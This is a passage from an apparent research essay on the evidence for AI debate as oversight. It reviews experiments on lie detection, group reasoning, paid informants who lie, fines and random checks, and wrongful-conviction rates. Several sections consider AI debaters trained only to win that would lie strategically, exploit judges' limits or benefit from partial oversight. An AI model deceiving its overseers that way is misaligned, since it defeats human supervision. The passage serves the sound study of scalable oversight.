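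If debaters care only about winning and the judge can't check anything they say, rebuttal doesn't help the judge find the truth. Each debater can make the same speeches, for the same rewards, whether its answer is true or false. If both sides play as well as possible, the judge will choose "yes" equally often whether the true answer is yes or no. When each answer is true half the time, the judge will be right half the time, however many rounds there are.

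Of the objections, this one holds up best in a structured exchange. But it fails if the judge can check something that separates the true answer from the false one, such as a quotation, a sum or one valve. Even without such a check, a real liar might not be able to invent a consistent story fast enough, whereas the theory assumes unlimited skill at lying. How much these replies help depends on how far the debaters can reduce a difficult question to something checkable, and on how good the liar is.

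### Reading honesty from behaviour

A judge who can't check what the debaters say probably can't do much better than chance at recognising a liar by how they say it. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had no special training or equipment. The judges classified 54% of statements correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of true statements as true but only 47% of lies as lies, so they believed slightly more than half of the lies.

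These results vary little. Fewer than one in seven groups of judges averaged above 60%, and the best group reached 73%. In studies where judges caught more lies, they also tended to disbelieve more true statements, which suggests they were more suspicious rather than more perceptive. Professionals such as police officers do no better than students.

A later reanalysis, *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), examines the consequences of the usual practice of making half the statements lies. People who tend to believe what they hear will score better when most statements are true. With Bond and DePaulo's figures, judges would get about 60% right if nine statements in ten were true. A debate judge doesn't get this benefit, because one of the two assigned answers is always false, but has the advantage of comparing two speakers directly. Based on Bond and DePaulo's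 measure of how much more honest true statements appear, choosing the speaker who looks more honest would give the right answer about 57% of the time.

*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested psychologists' two explanations for this poor performance, that judges look for the wrong signs and that there are few reliable signs to find. There is good evidence for a shortage of signs, as nearly three-quarters of the 158 cues researchers have examined turned out to be unrelated to lying. Judges also strongly associate deception with seeming incompetent, which could hurt an honest debater who explains a difficult point badly. Bond and DePaulo found that people who are motivated to be believed, as every debater is, look more deceptive.

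The content of a statement is a somewhat better guide to whether the speaker is lying than the speaker's manner, because liars tend to give fewer details, but neither is likely to expose a lying AI system in a written debate. Replacing the human judge with an AI model would not obviously help, since *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) found that the models it tested were more likely than people to accept statements as true.

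These experiments mean that a judge who can't assess the arguments has almost nothing else to base a decision on. They don't show that judges will fail in debates, because the typical judge in the experiments heard a stranger speak for less than a minute, with no equally informed opponent to reply and no documents to compare.

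## Arguments over answers that can be shown to be right

Many psychologists who study group reasoning take a position between the two described so far. They expect the truth to win an argument if somebody can demonstrate it, but make no such prediction otherwise. Most of their evidence comes from puzzles that few people solve alone but whose solutions anyone can explain in a few sentences.

### What makes an answer demonstrable

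Laughlin and Ellis (1986), in *Demonstrability and social combination processes on mathematical intellective tasks*, set four conditions for a demonstrable answer:

1. The group agrees on a system of ideas for dealing with the problem, such as arithmetic or the ordinary meanings of words.
2. There is enough information to settle the answer within that system.
3. Members who can't solve the problem know enough to recognise a correct solution when somebody proposes it.
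4. The member with the correct solution has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

If all four hold, a single correct member should be able to persuade the whole group. Psychologists call this prediction "truth wins". Under a weaker rule, "truth-supported wins", the correct member also needs the support of at least one other member. Under majority rule, more than half the group must be right before the discussion starts.

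The table shows how often a group of five would reach the right answer under each rule, if its members first work independently.

| Share of people who solve the problem alone | Truth wins | Truth-supported wins | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 26% | 6% |
| 60% | 99% | 91% | 68% |

The predictions differ most on hard problems, so those are the best problems for testing which rule a group follows. In *Social decision schemes of the same four-person groups*, Laughlin, Kerr and colleagues (1976) studied such rules by giving the same groups two different tasks.

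*Information-sharing and aggregation models for interacting minds* (2011) models "truth wins" formally by assuming that each group member either knows the answer or knows that they are guessing, so nobody is confidently wrong. The experiments that matter most for debate drop this assumption by using problems with a tempting false answer.

In one of these problems, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The options are "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined".

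The answer is "yes" whether or not Linda is married. If she is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. Anyone who knows what "married" means can check this in a few seconds. Yet most people choose "cannot be determined", because the problem doesn't say whether Linda is married. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, gave this problem to 215 people online, and only 19 of them answered "yes" for a valid reason.

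### The effect of a single argument

In their first experiment, Trouche and colleagues asked 42 students in Paris to solve three short problems, including the bat-and-ball problem. After each answer, the student read an earlier participant's argument and could then change the answer. The arguments for right and wrong answers were similar in length. They were in print, so tone of voice and facial expression could not make them seem more confident.

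In 40 cases, a student with a wrong answer read an argument for the right one, and in 18 (45%) the student switched. In 35 cases, a student with the right answer read an argument for a wrong one, and nobody switched. The 45% is more relevant to debate, because the students who started with the right answer had already worked it out for themselves, which a debate judge has not done.

The online participants who got the Paul and Linda problem wrong behaved much like the Paris students. Of 166 people who had chosen "cannot be determined", 65 (39%) switched after reading an argument for "yes", and 62 of those 65 could then justify their new answer correctly. Confidence made little difference, as the more confident half of the 166 switched only slightly more often than the less confident half (42% against 36%), a gap that could easily be chance.

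Two follow-up experiments came closer to what a debate judge does. In one, people answered the problem and then read an argument for each answer. Of the 55 people in the analysis, 5 (9%) were right before reading the arguments and 26 (47%) were right afterwards. If each person had been judging a short debate, the honest side would still have lost more often than it won.

In the other, Trouche and colleagues changed the question to whether a married person is looking at somebody who is also married. The answer now depends on Linda, so "cannot be determined" is correct. The old argument for "yes" used all the same words but was no longer valid, and it persuaded only 1 of 26 people. Readers were evidently responding to the logic and not just the wording. However, the bad argument also went against people's intuition, whereas a dishonest debater will often be arguing for the answer that people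 find intuitive.

### The effect of discussion

Groups that can talk do better than people who read one argument. Moshman and Geil (1998) used the Wason selection task, a test of logic. In a typical version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, and the task is to choose the cards that could show the rule to be false. The correct choice is A and 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose the 4, although nothing on its other side could break the rule. Trouche and colleagues report that 10% to 20% of Moshman and Geil's participants succeeded alone, compared with 70% to 80% in small groups.

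Trouche and colleagues then gave the Paul and Linda problem to students in Switzerland, who answered alone and afterwards discussed it in groups of three to five until they agreed. The share of correct answers rose from 22% to 63% among the 87 students in the analysis. All eleven groups that began with at least one correct member adopted the right answer. In five of them, one student persuaded the rest of the group, who had all agreed on a wrong answer.

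Three more groups found the answer although none of their members had it at the start. In *DeliData* (2021), a collection of online group discussions of the Wason task, nobody had the right answer before the discussion in 43.8% of the groups where somebody had it afterwards. Groups talked a member out of the correct answer in 4% of the discussions. Arguing can therefore produce a correct answer as well as spread one. In an AI debate with assigned answers, however, the honest side has the correct answer from the start.

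These groups were small enough for everyone to hear the person who was right. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, tested 12 university classes with an average of 19 students. The students worked alone for five minutes. Then half the classes could talk to their neighbours, while the other half could only look at their neighbours' answers.

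When students could talk, the right answer spread from neighbour to neighbour. In one class it spread from only 2 of the 14 students. Students who could only look at each other's answers improved no faster than they had while working alone. In one of the classes that could talk, no one had the right answer when discussion began, and the class never found it.

Mercier and Claidière (2021), in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, repeated the test at a science festival with 1,958 people in 33 groups, some with more than 200 members. On the Paul and Linda problem, 12% were right before the discussion and 84% after it. On a version of the bat-and-ball problem, the figure rose from 41% to 91%. Everyone in this study discussed the problems, so the evidence that discussion caused the improvement comes mainly from the earlier study's comparison with silent classes.

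The festival groups also show that discussion can correct systematic judge error. Of the 13 groups that worked on these two problems, only 2 had a majority with the right answer before talking, and all 13 did afterward. This is a reason to let a panel of debate judges confer before voting, at least when one of them is likely to understand the winning argument.

Other groups at the festival discussed facts that nobody could prove on the spot. For the number of lifts in the Empire State Building, which is 73, the average person's error fell from 55 to 48 after discussion. For the number of goals in the 2010 football World Cup, which is 145, it fell from 96 to 52. Part of that improvement came from extreme guesses moving closer to the rest, and the groups' average answers did not become consistently more accurate. The sizes of the gains are hard to compare across the two kinds of problem because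 success was measured differently, but a good reason for a guess clearly did not settle a question as a proof did.

In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues (2015) asked members of the public in three countries, European managers and psychologists of reasoning to predict how groups would do on the Wason task. Every sample underestimated how much discussion helped. People may therefore be too sceptical about whether ordinary judges can follow a surprising argument when it is short and conclusive.

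### Majorities, authority and confidence

People might adopt the right answer because of who holds it and not because of the argument for it. Claidière and colleagues tested this by giving people who had got the Paul and Linda problem wrong different kinds of information about the right answer:

| Information received | Share who switched to the right answer |
|---|---|
| 45 of 50 earlier participants chose the right answer | 0% |
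| An argument for each answer, and 45 of 50 chose the right one | 62% |
| An argument for each answer, and 45 of 50 chose the wrong one | 47% |
| The experimenters say which answer is right | 39% |
| The experimenters say which answer is right and give an argument for it | 78% |

The majority had no effect on its own, and with arguments present its effect was small enough to be due to chance. The experimenters' endorsement did have an effect, but an honest debater has no equivalent to it, because the opponent also claims to be right.

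Claidière and colleagues also tested whether an argument loses its force as people pass it on. People who had changed their minds wrote down an argument for the new answer, people in the next round read it, and this continued for eight rounds. The arguments were as convincing at the end as at the beginning. People apparently reconstructed the reasoning instead of copying it. Some people read only a fragment of the argument, that Linda's marital status makes no difference. Fewer of them were convinced, but 18 of the 26 who were convinced then wrote out the full argument.

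The evidence on confidence is more mixed. Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) had pairs solve easy mathematical problems. When the more confident partner was right, all 24 pairs adopted that partner's answer. When the more confident partner was wrong, 7 of 12 pairs adopted the wrong answer. In some of those 12 pairs, the other partner may also have been wrong, leaving nobody to defend the right answer. Even so, the right answers should have been easy to prove.

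Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, found that confidence influenced groups more than correctness did. Members who were the only ones with the right answer but weren't sure of it tended to keep quiet. Trouche and colleagues point out that in a multiple-choice test, some of these members will have guessed, so they can't show why their answer is right. In their own Swiss experiment, they counted an answer as correct only if it came with a valid reason. In 4 of the 11 groups that had a correct member, the most confident member was wrong, but the group still chose the correct answer.

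Debate removes one of these problems, because the honest side has to speak even when it feels unsure. But it also gives the dishonest side a strong incentive to sound certain.

### Where demonstration fails

The same research includes a simple arithmetic problem on which the correct answer often lost. A stamp collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The collector paid €140 and received €160, for a profit of €20. Many people say €10, because they treat buying the stamp back at a higher price as a loss that cancels the first profit.

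Trouche and colleagues gave the stamp problem and two other arithmetic puzzles to 151 French schoolchildren aged about ten. On the other two puzzles, 14 of the 15 groups that had a correct member adopted the correct answer. On the stamp problem, only 8 of 13 such groups did. An earlier experiment with pairs of adults gave similar results.

The children who said €20 could show their sums, but Trouche and colleagues suspect they could not explain why the other answer was wrong. An honest debater may face the same difficulty, because a judge who sees a sound argument for one answer and a seemingly sound argument for another needs to know which one contains the mistake. A different example sometimes helps. When undergraduates solved a version with two different objects instead of one, the share who gave the tempting wrong answer fell from 46% to 12%.

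Demonstration can also fail because the listener lacks a necessary concept. Levin and Druyan (1993) gave children a physics problem that required them to distinguish ordinary speed from speed of rotation, and discussion made their answers worse. Stanovich and West (1999) gave adults arguments on both sides of several problems. The argument for the standard answer persuaded more people on most problems, but not on those about base rates (how common something is to begin with). Trouche and colleagues note that experts themselves have disagreed about some of those problems. AI debate is meant for judges who know much less than the debaters, so the judges will probably often lack concepts they need.

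Beliefs about the conclusion are another obstacle. Someone might accept the argument "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" because the conclusion is true, even though it doesn't follow from the premises. In *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, groups judged the validity of such arguments better than individuals did, but the improvement was modest compared with that on the Wason task. Discussion reduced the effect of belief only slightly.

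In *The Wisdom of the Small Crowd*, Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2023) ran a computer simulation of groups whose members overrate arguments for what they already believe. Whether this bias helped or harmed a group depended on how strong it was among the members holding each belief. Small groups in the simulation found the truth more often than large ones. The large festival groups succeeded, but they had a short proof to share, which makes it easier for one person to correct many others.

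### Information that only one member has

A group can also fail because no member has the whole case for the right answer and members don't share what they know. *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (2024) lists this among the common causes of poor group decisions, along with deferring to others' preferences and paying too little attention to dissent.

Suppose three people are choosing between two job applicants, Ann and Bea. Ann has six merits and Bea has four, all equally important. Everybody knows Bea's four merits, but each person knows only two of Ann's, with no overlap between them. Each therefore prefers Bea by four to two. If they pooled what they know, they would prefer Ann by six to four. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

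Stasser and Titus (1985) gave student groups a choice of this kind between candidates for student president. Most groups chose the best candidate when every member had all the information, but few did when it was divided among them. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. They found that groups spent much more time on information everybody already had, and were eight times less likely to find the best option when the information was divided.

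No member of such a group has a correct solution to demonstrate, which Laughlin and Ellis's conditions require. The members may also stop looking because they already agree. A debate between two equally informed opponents should do better, as in Milgrom and Roberts's model, because the debater assigned to Ann would gain by mentioning all six of her merits. The problem could return if each judge on a panel notices a different flaw and never mentions it to the others.

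### Arguments between paid workers

Most of these puzzles come from psychology laboratories, but two systems have used argument to improve ordinary paid work. Crowdsourcing platforms pay large numbers of people for short tasks, such as labelling sentences, and usually combine the answers by voting, which does not correct mistakes that workers share.

Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) built a system called MicroTalk, in which some workers justify their answers and others reconsider theirs after reading a justification from someone who disagrees. Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2019) built Cicero, which puts two workers who disagree into a live discussion. They compared the two approaches on a task where workers decided whether a sentence expresses a particular relation, such as that a person lived in a certain place. Reading a written justification raised the average worker's accuracy by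 6.8 percentage points, while live discussion raised it by 16.7. On a word-association game with many possible answers, discussion raised accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%.

The difference between the two systems suggests that it helps to answer the other person's particular mistake. That is encouraging for debate, where the honest side can reply to the opponent. But Cicero's workers could also talk with the person they were trying to persuade. In the basic form of debate, the judge says nothing, so the honest side has to guess what the judge has misunderstood.

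### Opponents who want to be right

The puzzles in these experiments have solutions short enough to explain in one speech, and Irving and Askell wanted to avoid such questions when testing debate. The results are more useful as evidence about the end of a debate, when the two sides have narrowed their disagreement to something the judge can check. At that point, people who understand the terms will often accept a correct demonstration, even if it surprises them. But the honest side may not get that far, because its opponent is trying to prevent it.

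The people who defended wrong answers in these experiments believed them, and had no reason to keep resisting the proof once they had seen it. Nobody prepared the most convincing possible case for the false answer. In Trouche and colleagues' experiments, the arguments for wrong answers came from people explaining an honest mistake.

In one Swiss group, a member had the correct answer to the Paul and Linda problem, "yes", but the group rejected it, arguing that "married" and "not married" may not cover everyone, such as widowers and people in civil unions. Trouche and colleagues left the group out of their analysis because its members had understood the logic and had a defensible reason for their answer. These students objected in good faith, but a debater rewarded for winning could make similar objections on purpose, undermining the agreement about terms that Laughlin and Ellis's first condition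 requires.

Conflicting interests don't always stop people from learning from each other. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) replaced group discussion of the Wason task with competitive auctions, in which participants' interests could conflict. The participants learned as much as members of cooperative groups did, and could apply what they learned to new problems. Maciejovsky and Budescu attribute this to participants pooling information and getting feedback on their decisions through the payoffs. A judge using debate to settle a question with no known answer would not get that feedback.

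## Laboratory contests between paid truth-tellers and paid liars

In most of the group experiments, people who defended a wrong answer believed it. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth*, studied speakers who knew the right answer and could earn money by hiding it. Their 324 participants were students at a large public university, and the questions were maths problems from the SAT, an American university admissions test.

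Each problem had two possible answers, a and b. The students had 60 seconds to choose one. They earned 50 cents for a correct answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one and got nothing if they left the problem blank. A control group worked alone. In the other groups, the experimenter picked two students at random before each problem and showed them the correct answer. Each of these informants then told the rest of the group "a" or "b".

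One informant, the ally, gained 50 cents for every listener who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every one who answered wrongly. The other, the adversary, had the opposite payoffs. With the usual 11 listeners, each informant could win or lose up to $5.50 on a problem. Both were free to lie or tell the truth.

The listeners knew all of this except which informant was which. Everyone sat behind partitions, and the listeners got both statements at once, either on paper or read out by the experimenter, so they couldn't look for a liar's hesitation. The experimenter chose new informants for each problem so that informants couldn't build a reputation.

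### Bare claims and the rule about agreement

When the informants could only say "a" or "b", their statements were cheap talk, at least for listeners who couldn't solve the problem. In theory, these listeners should ignore both informants and do no better than the control group.

The result was close to that prediction. Boudreau and McCubbins estimate that hearing the two claims raised a listener's chance of answering correctly by 14 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to 28 points. Listeners earned about 6 cents more per problem than the control group, a difference that could also be due to chance.

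Even this small gain seems to have come from cases where the adversary told the truth. In those cases, both informants gave the same correct answer, and listeners were 37 points more likely to get the problem right than in the others. Without these cases, listeners earned no more than people working alone.

Listeners apparently believed any answer that both informants gave. This worked well, because the ally had no reason to lie and the two informants both lied about the same problem only twice. But the rule helps only if the adversary sometimes tells the truth, since an adversary who always lies will never agree with an ally who never lies.

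Judges in AI debate can't count on this help. Debaters with assigned answers always disagree. Debaters who choose their own answers, as Irving and colleagues proposed, may agree only because both expect the judge to find that answer convincing.

### An exchange of reasons

In another version of the experiment, an informant who recommended an answer also had to give a reason for it. Informants could write their own reason or take one from a short list that included correct and incorrect ones. They took turns making up to three statements each, and could reply to each other but not change their answers. The listeners then read a transcript and had 60 seconds to decide.

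The ally now always told the truth and the adversary always lied, so listeners could never rely on the two agreeing. Even so, they were 44 percentage points more likely than the control group to answer correctly. When informants had to pay $1 for each statement, the gain was 43 points.

This condition is the most like an AI debate of any in the experiment, and the result is encouraging. The reasons probably worked because a listener who can't solve a problem may still be able to see that a step in an explanation is wrong. They can't have made the adversary more honest. Boudreau and McCubbins had allowed for listeners spotting errors in this way when they predicted that cheap talk would otherwise be useless.

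The 44 points probably exaggerate how much the reasons helped, because Boudreau and McCubbins counted a blank as a failure to answer correctly. If 44 in every 100 answers had changed from blank to correct, and nothing else had changed, average earnings would have risen by 22 cents per problem, but they rose by only 13 cents. The two figures come from different statistical models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the debate also led some people to answer wrongly when they would otherwise have left a blank. People earned about 7 cents more per problem after a free exchange of reasons than after bare claims, a difference that was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis.

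### Fines and checks

Boudreau and McCubbins also tried to make the informants more honest. In some groups, an informant who lied paid a fine of $1, $5 or $15. In others, the experimenter checked the informants' statements and replaced any false one with the correct answer before the listeners received it. The checks covered either every problem or a random half of them, and in some versions an informant caught lying also paid $1 or $2.

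The table shows the main results. The middle column compares informants with those who made bare claims, and the last column compares listeners with people who worked alone.

| Addition to the bare claims | Change in informants' chance of telling the truth (points) | Change in listeners' chance of a correct answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | +14 (not significant) |
| Exchange of reasons, free | −11 (not significant) | +44 |
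| $1 fine for every lie | +41 | +51 |
| $5 fine for every lie | +45 | +50 |
| $15 fine for every lie | +44 | +56 |
| Checks on half the problems, no fine | +5 (not significant) | +23 |
| Checks on half the problems, $1 fine if caught | +41 | +46 |
| Checks on every problem, no fine | +22 (not significant) | +54 |

The $15 fine worked because lying always leaves an adversary with less money than telling the truth. An adversary who lies and fools all 11 listeners wins $5.50 but pays the $15 fine, for a net loss of $9.50. An adversary who tells the truth can lose at most $5.50.

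The three fines had statistically indistinguishable effects on honesty, even though a $1 fine should deter lying much less than a larger one. Each listener whom a lie turns from the right answer to the wrong one is worth $1 to the adversary, so a lie that turns two listeners is profitable even after a $1 fine.

Boudreau and McCubbins point out that a lie about an easy problem fools few people and so may not be worth even $1. Many students may also have disliked lying and needed only a small reason not to. Neither explanation gives much reason to expect honesty from an AI system trained only to win. On a hard question, it could expect a lie to fool most judges, and nothing in its training would have made it reluctant to lie. To deter it, the penalty would have to be larger than the expected gain from lying.

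Listeners could still follow the same rule about agreement when lies were fined. In the regressions, hearing two true statements was worth about 25 cents to a listener when the informants made bare claims, and about 19 cents when lies were fined $1. Boudreau and McCubbins conclude that listeners did not benefit from two true statements under the smaller fines. However, the estimates they rely on measure how much the benefit differed from the bare-claims condition, so they can be close to zero even if listeners benefited in both conditions.

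Detecting lies is the harder problem for AI debate. The experimenter knew every answer and could fine every false statement, but a supervisor can't do this on a question that only the debaters can answer. Random checks are more realistic, because a supervisor may be able to establish the truth about some questions with great effort.

Checking half the problems without a fine did little to discourage lying, and listeners gained mainly because some of the lies never reached them. Adding a $1 fine for lies that were caught made informants about as honest as they were when every lie drew a $1 fine. Boudreau and McCubbins did not test checking fewer than half the problems, and a supervisor would probably have to rely on far fewer checks.

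Some listeners gave wrong answers even when the experimenter had corrected every false statement. Afterwards, people who had behaved oddly said they had been bored, made a mistake or wanted to see what would happen. Boudreau and McCubbins mention an earlier experiment that paid people for predicting heads on a hidden coin toss, whether or not they were right. Only 86% of the predictions were heads. Some of judges' errors in debate experiments will similarly have nothing to do with the arguments.

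### Weak listeners and hard problems

The 44-point gain is an average, and the gain could have varied widely between listeners and between problems. In a second analysis of these experiments, *Competition in the Courtroom*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) divided the students by their SAT maths scores. The stronger half were in the top 9% of test-takers nationally. The weaker half ranged from the 27th to the 87th percentile, so few were bad at maths by ordinary standards. Boudreau and McCubbins classed a problem as hard if fewer than half of the control group solved it. The control group's success rates ranged from 6% to 46% on the hard problems and from 54% to 90% on the easy ones.

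The table gives estimated earnings per problem, in cents. A listener who got everything right would earn 50.

| Condition | Weaker listeners | Stronger listeners | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Bare claims | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| Exchange of reasons, free | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| $1 fine for every lie | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| Checks on half the problems, no fine | 32 | 29 | 50 | −9 |

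The estimated gap in earnings between weaker and stronger listeners was 7 cents both when informants exchanged reasons and when listeners worked alone. Boudreau and McCubbins conclude that the exchange of reasons closed the gap, because it was no longer statistically significant, but the estimate had only become less precise. The confidence interval runs from −6 to 22 cents with reasons and from 4 to 11 for people working alone. The results better support the more modest conclusion that weaker listeners can learn a lot from a debate, since their earnings tripled from 9 cents to 27.

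The difference between easy and hard problems is much clearer. When given reasons, listeners earned 45 cents on easy problems and 12 cents on hard ones. If they answered every problem, they got about 95% of the easy ones and 62% of the hard ones right.

On hard problems, listeners who read an exchange of reasons earned no more than those who heard bare claims. This comparison slightly understates the value of reasons, because informants who made bare claims sometimes agreed, which gave listeners a clue, while those who gave reasons never did. The reasons may have made up for the loss of that clue. The $1 fine is a better comparison. It raised earnings on hard problems to 36 cents, so listeners could use a correct answer when they had grounds to trust it, but they could not reliably work out from the arguments which answer to trust.

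Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that the reasons on hard problems were too difficult for most listeners, or that the informants gave up on explanation and simply accused each other of lying. Some features of the experiment may also have made the hard problems harder than they would be in a real debate:

- The informants saw the correct answer, but being shown an answer is not the same as understanding it. An ally who could not have solved the problem may not have been able to explain the solution.
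- Listeners had only a minute to read the transcript and decide.
- Each informant could make only three statements, which left little room to break a hard question down into easier ones.

However, the adversaries were students chosen at random, with no practice at deception. More skilled liars might have lowered the listeners' earnings on hard problems further.

This pattern matters for supervising a system more capable than its supervisor. An organisation can hire better judges or train the ones it has, but it can't choose easier questions. Debate is meant for questions that the judge would get wrong alone, and these will make up more of the questions that matter as AI systems improve. In a trial that mixes easy and hard questions, debate could produce good results on average while helping very little on the hard ones. Experimenters should report results separately for the questions that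 unaided judges usually get wrong.

Boudreau and McCubbins analysed ability and difficulty separately, so their results don't settle whether stronger listeners can follow an exchange of reasons on a hard problem. If stronger listeners can, the solution may be to find better judges.

With checks but no fine, listeners did almost perfectly on easy problems, but on hard ones they lost 9 cents per problem, which is worse than if they had left every answer blank. They may have trusted the informants more because they knew about the checks, while the adversary kept lying on the problems where a lie was most likely to work. If so, partial oversight can do harm by making people trust a source that has not become more honest.

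The figures for individual conditions are noisy, however. When half the problems were checked, a $2 fine should have worked at least as well as a $1 fine, but listeners earned 14 cents on hard problems with the larger fine and 43 cents with the smaller one. The overall difference between easy and hard problems in the exchange of reasons is more reliable, since it appeared both when the reasons were free and when each statement cost $1.

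### When one side knows something the other doesn't

The ally and the adversary both knew the correct answer, but in many disputes only one side knows the decisive fact and the other has to discover it. *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2000) tested whether such facts are more likely to emerge when the parties run the proceedings or when the decision-maker does.

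In the party-led version, the two sides controlled which facts came out and how, while a referee listened in silence and then decided. In the judge-led version, the referee ran the inquiry and the parties were only witnesses with an interest in the result. The party who deserved to lose held damaging information.

When the party who deserved to win knew nothing about what the opponent was hiding, the judge-led inquiry uncovered more of the hidden information and led to more accurate decisions. When that party had a clue, the party-led procedure did better on both measures.

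For example, suppose someone is selling a boat with a badly repaired crack in the hull. A buyer who doesn't know about the crack may argue about the engine and never mention the hull. A referee who questions the seller about every part of the boat is more likely to discover the crack. But a buyer who has found a bill for hull repairs knows exactly what to ask and has more reason than the referee to keep asking.

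Two copies of the same AI system should be closer to the second case, because each knows roughly what the other knows and where a false argument is likely to be weak. An obfuscated argument is closer to the first, because the honest side has no clue to where the error is. Block and colleagues' results suggest that a silent judge is a poor choice then. However, a judge who knows much less than the debaters may not know what to ask either, and the referee in the experiment did not face an expert witness on a technical subject.

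A second paper based on these experiments, *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding* (Block and Parker, 2000), looked at the cases where the decisive information never came out. These cases test the inference that silence counts against the party more likely to have proof, which Shin's argument for advocates depends on.

The decision-makers did not reason this way. When the information stayed hidden, those who had run the inquiry decided more accurately than those who had only listened to the parties, the opposite of what Shin's model predicts. Referees who had only listened were also more likely to split the disputed sum equally. A debate judge usually has to pick one of two answers, but a judge who reports a probability can do much the same by answering 50%. This avoids a confident mistake, but it gives the supervisor no information and gives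 neither debater a reason to behave differently next time.

### What people make of silence

People also have trouble interpreting silence in simpler settings. Suppose a seller knows the quality of a product, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 5. The seller wants the buyer to think the quality is high, and can either show an unforgeable certificate of the quality or show nothing.

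A seller with a 5 will show it. The buyer should then expect a silent seller to have between 1 and 4, or 2.5 on average, so a seller with a 4 gains by showing it too. The same reasoning applies to a 3 and then to a 2. Only a seller with a 1 has no reason to show it, so the buyer can treat silence as a 1. The buyer therefore learns the quality in every case, even though the only seller is biased.

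This reasoning requires a suspicious buyer. If the buyer always takes silence to mean 2.5, sellers with a 1 or a 2 will say nothing. The average quality among those sellers is 1.5, so the buyer will overestimate it by one point.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this prediction in a laboratory game with one sender and one receiver. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and those who withheld more did so largely because they expected silence to work.

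This is evidence against relying on a single interested adviser, as in consultancy. It also strengthens the case for an opponent, because the kind of naivety Jin and colleagues found would do no harm in Milgrom and Roberts's model. But Jin and colleagues' game had no opposing sender, so it did not test whether an opponent would supply the information that the first sender withholds.

Debate judges also have to draw inferences from silence in a way that Milgrom and Roberts's model does not cover. The judge in Irving and colleagues' holiday example relied on the fact that nobody raised certain objections, and a judge in the five-valve debate would have to notice that nobody showed a broken valve. Both inferences require the judge to ask what each debater would have said if the facts had been different. Block and Parker's referees and Jin and colleagues' receivers often failed to reason this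 way about much simpler questions.

Judges might improve with practice, since repeated feedback made receivers more sceptical. A supervisor could have judges decide many debates with known answers and tell them after each one whether they were right. But these judges would learn what silence usually means on those questions and from those debaters. On harder questions, an honest debater may say nothing because it can't find the flaw, and a judge who has learned to distrust silence would count this against the side that is right.

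## Trials: verdicts, lawyers and opposing experts

Courts have used adversarial argument for centuries, with far higher stakes than laboratory experiments. But researchers have no independent record of the correct verdicts, so they estimate courts' error rates indirectly, by studying wrongful convictions that later come to light and by comparing the verdicts of two decision-makers who heard the same case.

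### Counting exonerations

An exoneration is an official decision that a convicted person is no longer legally guilty. In 2006 Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court put the error rate of American criminal convictions at 0.027%, a figure calculated by dividing known exonerations by all felony convictions. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, call this silly. About 95% of felony convictions follow a guilty plea, and hardly anyone looks at those cases again.

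Gross and colleagues studied death sentences because lawyers and courts search hardest for mistakes when someone faces execution. American courts sentenced 7,482 people to death between 1973 and 2004, and 117 of them (1.6%) were exonerated in proceedings that began by the end of 2004. This figure is too low because many prisoners leave death row, usually for a life sentence. The search for mistakes then largely stops, and exoneration becomes about one-eighth as likely. Gross and colleagues therefore estimated how many prisoners would be exonerated if all of them stayed under threat of execution.

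As a simplified example of the method, suppose 1,000 people enter death row. Ten are exonerated in the first ten years, and another 490 leave for other reasons at the end of that period. Of the 500 who remain, 10 are exonerated in the next ten years. The chance of exoneration was 1% in the first decade and 2% in the second, so someone who stayed for both had about a 3% chance. A simple count would give 20 in 1,000, or 2%.

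With the real data, the estimate is 4.1% after 21 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 5.2%. The calculation assumes that people who leave death row are as likely to be innocent as those who stay. Gross and colleagues think that executed prisoners are less likely to be innocent and that those resentenced to life are more likely to be. Adjusting for this under their assumptions gives 4.4%. If one in ten exonerated prisoners were guilty, the 4.1% estimate would fall to 3.7%. They consider 4.1% conservative because it counts innocent prisoners as guilty if they aren't exonerated within 21 years.

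DNA evidence gives a higher figure for a different group of cases. Walsh (2021), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Wrongful Convictions, Virginia, 1973-1987*, looked at convictions where physical evidence produced a DNA profile of known origin. The DNA would support a claim of wrongful conviction in 12.6% of them, though that support falls short of proof of innocence.

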